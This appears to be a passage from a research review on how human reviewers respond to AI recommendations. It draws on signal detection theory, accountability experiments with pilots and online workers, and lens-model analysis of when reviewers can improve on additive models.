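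Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates the ability to tell cases apart from the amount of evidence a person requires. H is the hit rate (the share of defaulters flagged) and F is the false alarm rate (the share of good borrowers flagged). The function Z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve, where 50 per cent becomes 0:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

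criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Both officers have a sensitivity of 1.53, so they are equally good at telling defaulters from good borrowers. The first officer's criterion is 0.51 and the second's is −0.51. A lower criterion means a person needs less evidence before raising a flag.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures with 290 people. For each set of 16 words, participants judged whether a given theme was present. One group had no AI assistance. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4, which was right 70 per cent of the time. One of these saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation, and the third could also explore alternative interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but received no recommendation.

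The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. But all three groups with recommendations had a lower criterion than the group without AI, by 0.19 to 0.34 points, and the difference was largest for those who also saw an explanation. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as the group without AI. It took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation.

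Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but it isn't necessarily a change for the worse. People without AI were very cautious, with a baseline criterion of 1.16 in the researchers' statistical model, so the recommendations moved them closer to a neutral threshold. Whether that helps depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false match in a criminal investigation could put an innocent person under suspicion, but in a first check for a dangerous illness, missing a case may be worse than a false alarm.

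They also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different criterion. However, the participants were lay people, and this finding doesn't show whether knowledgeable people shift their criterion less when they see a recommendation. The main result is more secure. An organisation that introduces recommendations may find no change in its accuracy even though its mistakes now affect different people.

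### Advice from several models

Several recommendations that agree may shift people's judgement more than a single one does. Tsuchiya and Baba had 260 people predict one of three things: whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Each participant made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five models. Every model was right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for participants' first answers.

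With a single model, people predicting income were 71 per cent accurate, about the same as the model, while the typical participant in the dating task reached only 64 per cent. With three models, these figures rose to 74 and 68 per cent. Using three models instead of one made no significant difference in the reoffending task, and five models were no better than three in any task.

The gain from three models may just reflect better advice. If the models' errors were independent, a majority of three would be right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of five 84 per cent. The actual figures were presumably lower, because the models were all trained on the same 500 cases. Even so, a bank with several models might do better to use the majority prediction than to show a reviewer all the predictions.

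People responded very differently to unanimous and split advice. The table gives average reliance scores for participants who had three models, where switching to the majority's answer counts as reliance.

| Task | RAIR, all three agree | RAIR, two against one | RSR, all three agree | RSR, two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Reoffending | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
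| Dating | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.65 |

In the income task, when all three models were wrong, people who had answered correctly kept their answer only about a fifth of the time. When one model agreed with them, they kept it 60 per cent of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous advice as over-reliance. Some participants said they felt pressure to follow the majority, and others said the majority seemed more likely to be right.

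But people can have a low RSR without having been careless. A reviewer who can't tell which unanimous answers are wrong may do best to accept nearly all of them, even though she will then give up her own answer in most of the cases where she was right and the models were wrong. The RSR is therefore most useful as a sign of over-reliance when reviewers have some way of recognising the errors. When people's first answer differed from the models', their final answers were no less accurate after unanimous advice than after split advice, and in the income task they were more accurate (57 against 51 per cent). With five models, people became more accurate after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion.

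### What review can add to a strong forecaster

As models improve, more reviewers will be in the position of the people who judged hotel reviews. In forecasting, the models may already be as good as their reviewers. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) describes mixed results. Some researchers found large language models close to or above human level, but expert forecasters clearly beat AI systems in a public tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. That tournament predates the current generation of models, so the experts' lead may have shrunk or disappeared since.

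A weaker forecaster can still improve on a stronger one if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the model's typical error is m, the reviewer's is h, and their errors have a correlation of r. Neither is systematically too high or too low. If the final forecast gives the reviewer a weight of w and the model the rest, the average squared error is

(1 − w)² × m² + w² × h² + 2 × w × (1 − w) × r × m × h

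Giving the reviewer's forecast a small weight reduces the typical error only if the correlation between her errors and the model's is below the model's typical error divided by hers. If the model is typically off by 10 points and the reviewer by 12.5, her forecasts help as long as the correlation is below 0.8. At a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for her is about 29 per cent, which reduces the typical error from 10 to 9.4. At 0.8, the best weight is zero, and giving her any weight makes the forecast worse.

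Reading the model's forecast first probably makes this harder, since a reviewer who starts from the model's number will share more of its mistakes. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) approaches this problem with prompts that tell a model to predict whether people's forecasts will be too high or too low, or to aim for errors opposite to theirs. The paper uses 181 questions that have both expert and model forecasts. Another option is to train the model on human forecasts, so that people contribute what they know without having to correct each forecast. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small language model trained on both human forecasts and actual outcomes. It learns from the forecasters' average and from how much they disagreed.

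A reviewer's errors are most likely to differ from the model's when she has private information, such as news of an applicant's promotion. The laboratory experiments mostly remove this advantage. Sele and Chugunova's participants had exactly the facts that their model used, Benk and Miller's participants were given the same words as GPT-4, and the Joint Research Centre restricted its models to the information the professionals could see. Those professionals said in interviews that they were best at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities, but the experiment gave them little chance to do this. The losses in these experiments are therefore good evidence about reviewers who have only the model's information, but may understate what reviewers with more information can add.

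## Does holding reviewers to account change how they treat a model's output?

A loan officer who reviews a model's output has to consider her own position as well as the bank's money. She can point out that the model was also wrong if she accepts a bad output, but she alone is responsible for overriding a good one. Her employer can change these incentives through what it blames her for and what it asks her to explain.

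### When an override is worth the risk

A small calculation shows how the balance works. It is an illustration and not a finding about how reviewers behave. Suppose the officer thinks that the model's recommendation on an application is wrong with probability p, and that the opposite decision is right whenever the recommendation is wrong. L_a is the blame she expects for accepting a wrong recommendation, L_o is the blame for a wrong override, and k is the effort of justifying an override, in the same units. Her expected costs are

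accepting: p × L_a

overriding: (1 − p) × L_o + k

Overriding therefore costs her less when

p > (L_o + k) ÷ (L_a + L_o)

| Situation | L_a | L_o | k | She overrides when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no justification | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Equal blame, overrides need a justification | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A wrong override costs three times as much | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

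If accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one harm the bank equally, the bank would want an officer to override whenever she thinks a recommendation is more than 50 per cent likely to be wrong. An officer who has to justify only her overrides will instead accept recommendations that she thinks have a 50 to 70 per cent chance of being wrong.

The bank can remove this distortion by also asking for reasons when she accepts a recommendation. If explaining an acceptance takes her the same effort as explaining an override, k is added to both options and cancels, and the threshold returns to 0.5. If the bank asked for reasons only when she accepts, the threshold would fall to 0.3, and she would override some recommendations she thinks are more likely right than wrong.

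The formula takes p as given, but the officer usually has to read the file to find out whether the recommendation is wrong. Suppose that reading it takes 0.05 units of effort and always reveals an error, and that she accepts the recommendation if she doesn't read it. With L_a = 1 and no justification required, reading is worth the effort if the model is wrong in more than 5 per cent of cases. If justifying each override takes another 0.4 units, finding an error leaves her only 0.6 units better off, and the threshold rises to 8.3 per cent. A bank that asks for reasons only when she overrides may therefore discourage her from looking for errors. She also has less reason to look as the model improves.

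### Blame that depends on the recommendation

A loan officer whose borrower defaults may get into more trouble if the model had recommended rejection. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) study this situation mathematically in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, a decision maker faces an extra penalty when she goes against a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. The penalty could come from an audit or public criticism. It could also come from loss aversion, if a recommendation sets the point from which people measure gains and losses.

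Suppose that turning away a good borrower costs 1 and lending to a defaulter costs 4. A loan officer should then lend when the risk of default is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If lending against a recommendation to reject adds 5 to the cost of a default, she will lend only when the risk is at most 1 ÷ (1 + 4 + 5), or 10 per cent. She will therefore reject borrowers whose risk is between 10 and 20 per cent, even though she thinks they are worth the risk.

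McLaughlin and Spiess give an example in which the officer and the model have different information. In loan terms, the officer has one risk score and the model uses another, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The borrower defaults if the two scores add up to 1 or more. The model recommends rejection when its score is above 0.5, and the officer sees only this recommendation and her own score. The next table applies their formulas to the case where both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

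| Who decides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| Officer alone | 25% |
| Model alone | 25% |
| Officer with the recommendation, equal blame | 12.5% |
| Officer with the recommendation, a wrong override costs three times as much | 15.6% |
| Officer with the recommendation, too afraid ever to override | 25% |

Working with the model halves the officer's mistakes, because she overrides it when her own score is extreme. The more she fears a wrong override, the less her score influences the decision, and in the last row it has no influence. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in some situations any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none.

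They suggest that the algorithm less often give the recommendation people are afraid to contradict, and that it give none when it is unsure. The officer would then decide borderline cases on what she knows, and nobody could fault her for contradicting a recommendation. This wastes some of the model's information, so it helps only if the fear of contradicting the model does more harm than losing that information. These results assume that the reviewer knows exactly how informative each recommendation is, which few real reviewers do.

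Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, reached a related conclusion about experts who want to appear competent. In Prat's model, an expert whose employer can observe their actions may ignore private information and do what people expect a competent expert to do. This makes decisions worse and makes it harder for the employer to tell good experts from bad ones. Observing the consequences of those actions doesn't create this incentive. For example, if people believe that good loan officers rarely override a lending model's recommendations, an officer may accept a recommendation to lend to an applicant even after learning by phone that the applicant has lost his job.

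Prat's distinction resembles the one between process and outcome accountability, but observing an action is not the same as hearing the reasons for it. A manager who receives a monthly count of overrides knows how often the officer overrode the model, but not whether she had good reasons. Under process accountability, the officer could explain her reasons, such as the phone call.

### Strong incentives and good rules

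Both theories describe pressure to conform, yet when Arkes and colleagues held people accountable for accuracy, they followed a good rule less and did worse. In another of their experiments, which was about baseball, people who knew a lot about the sport were more confident than people with moderate knowledge, but they also followed the rule less and did worse.

Suppose a rule is right 70 per cent of the time and nothing else in the file helps predict the outcome. Someone who always follows the rule gets 70 per cent of the answers right. Someone who overrides it in a fifth of cases gets 62 per cent right, because each override has only a 30 per cent chance of being correct. When people are rewarded for accuracy, wrongly following the rule and wrongly overriding it count equally, so they should override it only when they think the chance that it is wrong exceeds 50 per cent. If they still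 overrode a rule that was right 70 per cent of the time, they must have overestimated their ability to tell when it was wrong. Stronger incentives don't correct that belief and may give people more reason to act on it.

Ashton studied professional auditors who rated company bonds, some of them with a mechanical aid. In *Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (1990), financial incentives, feedback and having to justify one's ratings improved the ratings of auditors without the aid but not of those with it. *Effects of Justification and a Mechanical Aid on Judgment Performance* (1992), however, found that both justification and the aid improved accuracy. A possible explanation for the 1990 result is that auditors without an aid could improve simply by being more consistent, while those with a good aid had little left to gain and could do worse by trying to beat it.

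These results may not apply to an officer with private information, whom an incentive to be accurate could encourage to make a justified override.

### Pilots and automated aids

Experiments on simulated flying bear more directly on whether reviewers check a machine's output. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that automated aids can cause. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it against other evidence, or despite evidence against it.

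Skitka had 80 students steer a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. The aid gave wrong instructions on six other occasions, and students followed 3.92 of these on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better than those without it, with 89 correct responses against 84.

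Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. Students made fewer of them when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses. Accountability for other parts of the work, such as speed, brought no comparable improvement. Similarly, holding a bank officer accountable for clearing a certain number of files a day gives her no reason to check the model.

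This is good evidence that accountability can make people check an aid against other information. The gauges were always right, so a student who saw one contradict the aid didn't need to weigh the two against each other. Even a high threshold for overriding the aid would not explain why someone who had read the gauge and trusted it would make a commission error. The students who made fewer errors probably looked at the gauges more often or took them more seriously.

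Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Telling some of the pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern among students and pilots.

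Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may add little to the accountability they feel. The correlation between felt accountability and checking the instruments is harder to interpret, because a careful pilot may check them and also describe herself as accountable without one causing the other. The null result for the instruction is probably more useful to a bank, which can change its instructions much more easily than its employees' sense of duty.

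In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students had to identify friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were held accountable. Each of the four combinations of reliability and accountability had only about 13 students, so the result needs a larger replication.

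Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested 40 people who shared resources with an automated partner in a computer game. The half who expected an interview afterwards shared a different amount from the others. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which may report the same experiment, also had 40 participants and found that those who expected to justify their strategy shared more and took more time. But Wilkins told the people who did not expect an interview that he was not collecting any data, so the groups also differed in whether they felt observed. The task had no recommendations for participants to accept or override.

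Wilkins searched the literature and found only two earlier studies of accountability in work with automation, one by Skitka and her co-authors and one by Shah and Bliss. That count leaves out the experiments with pilots, but there was still little research by 2019.

### When an evaluator can see who relied on the model

A more recent field experiment comes closer to comparing the two kinds of accountability. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers through the online labour market Upwork to sort blurred photographs into 16 categories. For each of 50 photographs, workers chose a category, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it differed from their answer. They knew that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

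Each worker received 10 dollars and then a score from a human-resources specialist. About 30 per cent of workers would be invited back for the same job at double the pay. In the control group, the specialist saw only the share of final answers that were right. In the other groups, she also saw how often each worker had switched to the AI system's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had been told to look for people who would be accurate in another session with the same AI assistance. Officially, therefore, switching affected the score only through its effect on accuracy.

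| | Only accuracy visible | Accuracy and switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to the AI recommendation | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Across 50 photographs, workers whose switching was visible changed about two fewer answers than the control group and got about 1.4 fewer right. They spent two seconds (roughly 10 per cent) longer on their first choice, but these choices were no more accurate. They didn't get better at deciding when to switch either. Even the control group, which got 79 per cent right, would have done better by always accepting the AI recommendation.

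Almog describes the workers' decision with a threshold similar to the one for overrides. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the recommendation whenever her confidence in her own answer is below κ, the probability that the recommendation is right. If she expects the evaluator to penalise her for switching, she should switch only when her confidence is below κ − λ, where λ is the penalty measured in wrong answers.

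Some of the workers who returned for the second job rated the accuracy and switching rates of 20 other returning workers, which gave an estimate of this penalty. They were more likely to be paired with workers they rated highly, and they earned money for each correct answer their partner gave. This gave them a financial reason to consider only expected accuracy, but they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, which makes λ about a third. For an AI system that is right 85 per cent of the time, the threshold would fall from 0.85 to about 0.52, so a worker who expected that penalty would keep an answer she thought only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

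The fear of being marked down therefore has some basis. Almog also cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which doctors rated colleagues as less skilled if they relied on generative AI. The effect on switching remained even when the specialist had been told that every candidate had a good record and the workers knew about this reassurance. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog paid participants only for accuracy, so what others thought of them did not affect their pay. Participants who had been made to worry about their image still relied less on the AI system and did worse.

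The evidence is less clear about what the workers thought their switching would reveal. Almog let them choose a sentence for their public profile that praised their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share who chose confidence more than doubled when the profile would also mention their use of AI. But Almog also reminded this group in the instructions that heavy use might worry future employers, which may have influenced their choice. The effect on switching during the main task doesn't have this problem, because the workers had not yet heard about the profile.

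The control group was under outcome accountability. The other groups were too, with part of their process also on display, but this was not process accountability because the specialist saw a number without reasons and was instructed to judge accuracy. A worker couldn't explain that she had trusted a system with a good record because a photograph was too blurred to recognise. The experiment is good evidence against publishing reviewers' reliance rates without context, but it can't show what would happen if reviewers had to explain how they used the recommendations.

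Almog's result also fits Prat's theory that observing people's actions can make their decisions worse, and it shows that people can conform without agreeing with the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess imagine a judge who is afraid to contradict an algorithm, while Almog's workers were reluctant to agree with one. In both cases, people move towards the choice they expect their evaluator to forgive. That may mean accepting the algorithm's output in a hospital that investigates departures from protocol, whereas data annotators who want to look competent seem to favour their own answers.

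### Whether reviewers feel responsible

Formal accountability may not work if a reviewer doesn't feel responsible for the decision, and researchers disagree about how AI affects this feeling. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that decision aids can weaken people's sense of responsibility and so erode accountability. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) tests the opposite hypothesis, that people feel more responsible when they work with an AI system than with a colleague. In its first experiment, people imagined assessing loan applications with one or the other, then rated their own responsibility for a bad result from 0 to 100.

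Both could be right about different moments. A loan officer may feel little responsibility during routine approvals, and a great deal after a borrower defaults and no one else can be blamed. Only responsibility she feels before deciding can make her check the file. Ratings of how responsible people would feel for an imagined failure can't establish whether she feels responsible at that point.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that even a conscientious reviewer can lose the ability to catch errors. In his experiments, systems that gave direct answers were associated with growing reliance, compared with systems that supported people's own deliberation. People who had come to rely on a system were worse at noticing when it later made mistakes, even obvious ones. He adds that time pressure and productivity targets make it sensible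 to accept outputs, because an official who stops to question one faces immediate consequences.

This is a reasonable account of how reviewers can come to approve outputs without checking them, and it fits the earlier calculation about reading files. Each correct output makes an error seem less likely, so checking seems less worthwhile. But Spatola's article describes no experiment that varied accountability. People who expected to explain their decisions might have stayed alert, or the habit of relying on direct answers might have outweighed that expectation.

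Many experiments on human review also attach few consequences to how well participants do. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers in which online workers made decisions with AI assistance. Of the 88 papers that described the components of their payments, 47 mentioned both a base payment and a bonus. Between 36 and 41 appear to have offered no bonus (the published counts are slightly inconsistent). Poor reviews by people on a flat fee may partly reflect the lack of an incentive to do better. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Sele and Chugunova paid for accuracy and reviewers still made a model's estimates slightly worse.

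### More checking or an easier defence

These findings could mean that accountability makes reviewers check more carefully, or that it makes them choose whatever is easiest to defend. A change in the override rate isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, but the reviewers' errors can help distinguish them.

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and overriding a wrong output always leads to the right decision. The table shows how her overrides might change after her employer makes her accountable.

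| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Total overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 16 | 80 |
| She checks more | 12 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 16 | 88 |
| She overrides more readily | 12 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 28 | 76 |

In signal detection theory, better checking raises the reviewer's sensitivity (her ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones), while a new threshold for overriding changes only her criterion. A manager who counted only the errors she caught would see the same improvement in the last two rows, even though her decisions got better in one and worse in the other.

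The flight simulations fit the first reading. Accountable students made fewer omission errors and fewer commission errors, and simply preferring to agree or disagree with the aid would not have made them notice events it failed to announce. The workers in Almog's study fit the second reading, because they took slightly more time and switched less but did not become more selective.

The difference may come from the evidence the reviewers had. The students could find the truth by looking at another part of the screen, so extra effort helped. Almog's workers had only a blurred photograph, and looking for two more seconds didn't make it clearer. The people in the experiments by Arkes and colleagues also had little information that could improve on the rule. If this explanation is right, accountability should help a loan officer catch an income that doesn't match the payslips in the file, but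 not predict which of two similar borrowers will lose his job next year. For that prediction, she can only agree or disagree with the model, and she is likely to choose whichever she expects her manager to forgive.

Other differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. The students in the flight simulations answered for their performance, while the visible figure in Almog's experiment showed participants' reliance on AI. The simulations are also more than twenty years old, and people now have far more experience with automated advice.

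Few experiments compare process and outcome accountability among people reviewing a model's output. Skitka and her co-authors mostly varied which results students had to answer for. Wilkins compared participants who expected an interview with participants who were not held accountable, and Almog added information about behaviour to an evaluation of outcomes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* describes a forecasting tournament that compared the two kinds of accountability directly, but its participants were not reviewing a model's forecasts.

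Researchers could test this directly by giving all reviewers the same recommendations and the same files, only some of which contain evidence that contradicts the model. One group would have to justify how they checked each recommendation, including those they accepted (process accountability). A second group would be accountable for the accuracy of their final decisions, and a third would not be accountable to anyone. If process accountability mainly makes reviewers examine the files more closely, the first group should do better than the others on files with contradicting evidence. If it mainly makes them cautious, their decisions should shift by about as much on the files without such evidence.

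## Does review work differently in simple and configural tasks?

The experiments with invented phones varied both accountability and the way cues combine, but participants had no model to help them. In the studies by Sele and Chugunova and by Almog, participants saw a model's output, but neither study compared elemental and configural tasks. The conclusions below about accountable reviewers in configural tasks are therefore inferred from separate lines of research. An equation from the 1960s helps connect them, because it separates the accuracy people get by adding up cues from the accuracy they get in other ways.

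### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed treating a person's judgement and the true value as two functions of the same cues. Researchers who use this lens model fit one additive rule to the true values and another to the judge's estimates. They then split the judge's accuracy into two parts:

r = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r (achievement) is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the true values.
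- R_e (task predictability) is the correlation between the true values and the best additive rule for predicting them.
- R_s (consistency) is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the additive rule that best describes those estimates.
- G (matching) is the correlation between the predictions of the two rules.
- C is the correlation between the errors of the two rules, meaning whatever each of them fails to explain.

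A loan officer has a high G if she gives income and debts roughly the relative weights they deserve. Her C is positive if the applicants she rates higher than her usual weights imply also tend to turn out better than an additive rule predicts. She may have noticed that two cues matter more in combination, or she may know something that isn't among the cues, and the equation can't separate these explanations.

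Because r is a correlation, it also misses some mistakes that would increase judgement error. For example, an officer whose estimates are all exactly 10 points too high still has an r of 1.

In the elemental phone task, without noise, R_e is 1, so the part with C disappears and r is simply G × R_s. In the configural task of Study 1, the best additive rule predicts 4.67 for every phone. It explains none of the differences between phones, so R_e is zero. (G has no defined value here, because a constant doesn't correlate with anything, but the additive part is still zero.) The equation reduces to

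r = C × √(1 − R_s²)

A student who strictly adds up cues has an R_s of 1 and therefore an r of zero, whatever weights she uses. A student who remembers every phone perfectly has a C of 1, an R_s of zero and an r of 1. R_s measures how well an additive rule describes a student's answers. The name "consistency" is misleading here, because the second student has an R_s of zero even though she gives the same answer every time she sees the same phone.

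An R_e of zero is unusual even among configural tasks. The next table gives R_e for several tasks in earlier experiments, calculated from their scoring formulas assuming no noise and that every combination of cues is equally common.

| Task | R_e |
|---|---|
| Elemental phones | 1.00 |
| Geometrical figures, Seitz and colleagues | 0.95 |
| Configural bugs, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.87 |
| Configural phones, Study 2 | 0.35 |
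| Configural phones, Study 1 | 0.00 |

R_e is high for the figures and bugs even though their cues multiply, so a reviewer who adds the cues could work on such a task for a long time before noticing a problem. Her mistakes would be largest in cases with extreme cue values, which may also be rare.

### What studies have found on each term

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper, collected lens model results from 78 papers that appeared between 1954 and 2006. They covered 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments, so its averages may differ slightly from these:

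| | All | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 259 | 200 | 27 |
| Achievement (r) | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Task predictability (R_e) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

Putting the overall averages into the equation gives 0.51 for the additive part and 0.02 for the rest. The total differs slightly from 0.55 because a product of averages isn't the average of the products. For experts, the two parts are 0.42 and 0.06, so about 13 per cent of their accuracy comes from something other than adding up the listed cues, compared with about 2 per cent for novices.

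The experts look worse than novices at matching the weights, but they also faced less predictable tasks. When Karelaia and Hogarth controlled for task predictability and C, expertise had no significant effect on matching or achievement, though experts were more consistent.

The low average C does not show that people rarely learn interactions, because it partly describes tasks with nothing non-additive to learn. Many experimental papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them, which was reasonable given how the experimenters had generated their data. C reached 1.00 in one environment. It averaged 0.13 where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves and 0.03 where researchers supplied the values. Karelaia and Hogarth suspect that judges who found or assessed their own cues also used information the researchers had left out of their models. If so, part of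 their apparent skill at combining cues comes from that extra information.

Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, object that earlier reviews did not correct for problems such as measurement error. They analysed 49 judgement tasks from 31 studies and found that correcting for these problems raised the estimates of the terms they examined. They left out C because earlier research had found it to be small, so their results don't show how correction would affect estimates of configural knowledge. The studies they collected show how much accuracy varies between professional tasks. In one, 43 bank loan officers assessed 60 large companies using five cues, and their judgements correlated at 0.51 with actual bankruptcies. In another, pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides, and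 their ratings had practically no correlation with how long patients survived.

In lens model research, bootstrapping means replacing a judge with the additive rule that best describes her own judgements. The rule applies her weights without her inconsistency, so its expected accuracy is G × R_e. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data this averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves. The advantage was 0.11 for novices and only 0.01 for experts. However, the rule also removes everything that C represents. In Study 1's configural task, replacing a student who had a perfect memory with her additive rule would reduce r from 1 to zero.

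### What a reviewer can add

The same terms show what a reviewer can contribute to an additive model. Suppose the model is already the best additive rule for the cues. The bank then fits a new additive rule that uses the reviewer's own estimate as well as the cues themselves, with whatever fixed weights work best. A standard result from regression gives the accuracy of the new rule, R:

R² = R_e² + C² × (1 − R_e²)

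Of G, R_s and C, only C appears in this formula, because the new rule can correct for how the reviewer weighs the cues. A reviewer who is very good at weighing income against debts adds nothing by doing so, because the model already does that.

Adding a reviewer would raise accuracy from 0.790 to 0.791 with Karelaia and Hogarth's overall averages, and from 0.740 to 0.749 with the averages for experts. These figures understate the potential gain, because C varies a lot and the tasks with a high C matter most. A reviewer with a C of 0.5 would raise accuracy from 0.74 to 0.81 in the experts' average task, and from zero to 0.5 in Study 1's configural task. A bank that combined only the model's output and the reviewer's estimate would usually gain less, because her mistakes in weighing the cues would remain in the result. If she had the experts' average G and R_s, the best such combination would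 reach 0.77 in the first task and 0.28 in the second. Reviewers who combine the two in their heads will probably do worse still, which fits the losses that Vaccaro and her co-authors found.

What a reviewer can add depends on the kind of model as well as the kind of task. If the model can learn interactions, the reviewer doesn't need to supply them, and she can improve on the model only by knowing facts it lacks or by catching errors in how it has learned.

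### Two reviews of phone 1

Phone 1 has all three features, and its true configural score is 1. An additive model predicts 4.67 for every phone, including this one. A reviewer who remembers that phone 1 sold badly can override the prediction with 1, which removes the whole error.

Remembering similar phones isn't enough for her to improve on the model's forecast. Suppose she remembers the other seven phones with their correct scores but has never seen phone 1. With s = 0.2 in the exemplar formula, her estimate is 5.84, so her override would make the forecast worse. If she also remembers phone 1, her estimate drops to 3.04, which is still too high but closer to the correct score than the model's forecast. Across all eight phones, her judgement error would be 1.30, compared with 2.33 for the additive model.

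Suppose the bank's supplier has replaced the additive model with a flexible one that has learned the interactions, and it predicts 1 for phone 1. This time the reviewer reasons additively, using the weights from the elemental task. She believes that each feature makes a phone more popular, perhaps because that was true in another market, so she adds 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 and expects a score of 7. She sees the model's prediction as an obvious malfunction and overrides it. If she is less sure and averages the two figures, she gets 4.

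| Model | Reviewer | Model's prediction | Reviewer's estimate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Remembers phone 1 exactly | 4.67 | 1.00 | 2.83 |
| Additive | Remembers only the other seven phones | 4.67 | 5.84 | 5.25 |
| Flexible | Adds up the cues | 1.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |

When a reviewer averages her judgement with the model's, she reduces both the error she adds when she is wrong and the improvement she makes when she is right. If the additive reviewer overrode the flexible model on all eight phones, the judgement error would rise from 0 to 3.06, and if she averaged every time it would rise to 1.53. Her additive reasoning would have led to no errors in the elemental task.

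Both reviewers may be equally conscientious. A manager who looked only at their overrides of phone 1 would see two large changes, each backed by a definite opinion. To tell the reviewers apart, the manager would need to know the true score or something about how the model works.

### Explaining a judgement cue by cue

Having to explain may make the additive mistake more likely. In De Langhe's example, a flashy colour helps sell a phone with a music player but hurts sales of a phone with businesslike features such as an extra-powerful battery. Suppose a review form has a separate line for each feature, and the reviewer writes that the colour is attractive and the battery is excellent. Each comment is reasonable on its own, but together they support a high forecast for a phone that few people will buy. A reviewer who remembers that a similar phone failed has a better reason for her forecast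 but no place on the form to record it.

The phone experiments give this worry some support, because process accountability made some students rely more on cue abstraction. De Langhe also cites research by Wilson and his co-authors in which people who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion and were less satisfied with their choices afterwards. However, Wilson's experiments were about preferences, not forecasts with a correct answer.

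The closest test suggests that explaining a judgment cue by cue does not strongly push people toward adding up the cues. In the configural experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, some participants stated how much toxin each feature contributed, which is much like filling in a form line by line. They were no more likely to rely on cue abstraction than participants who explained nothing.

But these participants had no model to disagree with, and they learned the true toxicity after every judgement in training. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether an override was right. Reviewers may also have to give reasons for a particular decision. When a flexible model predicts 1 without an explanation, a reviewer who can fully justify 7 has no way to justify 1. Even if she half remembers that the phone sold badly, she may decide that 7 is easier to defend. Earlier experiments found the same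 kind of pressure when people had to justify a choice between products. This risk seems plausible, especially where reviewers get little feedback, but the evidence is indirect.

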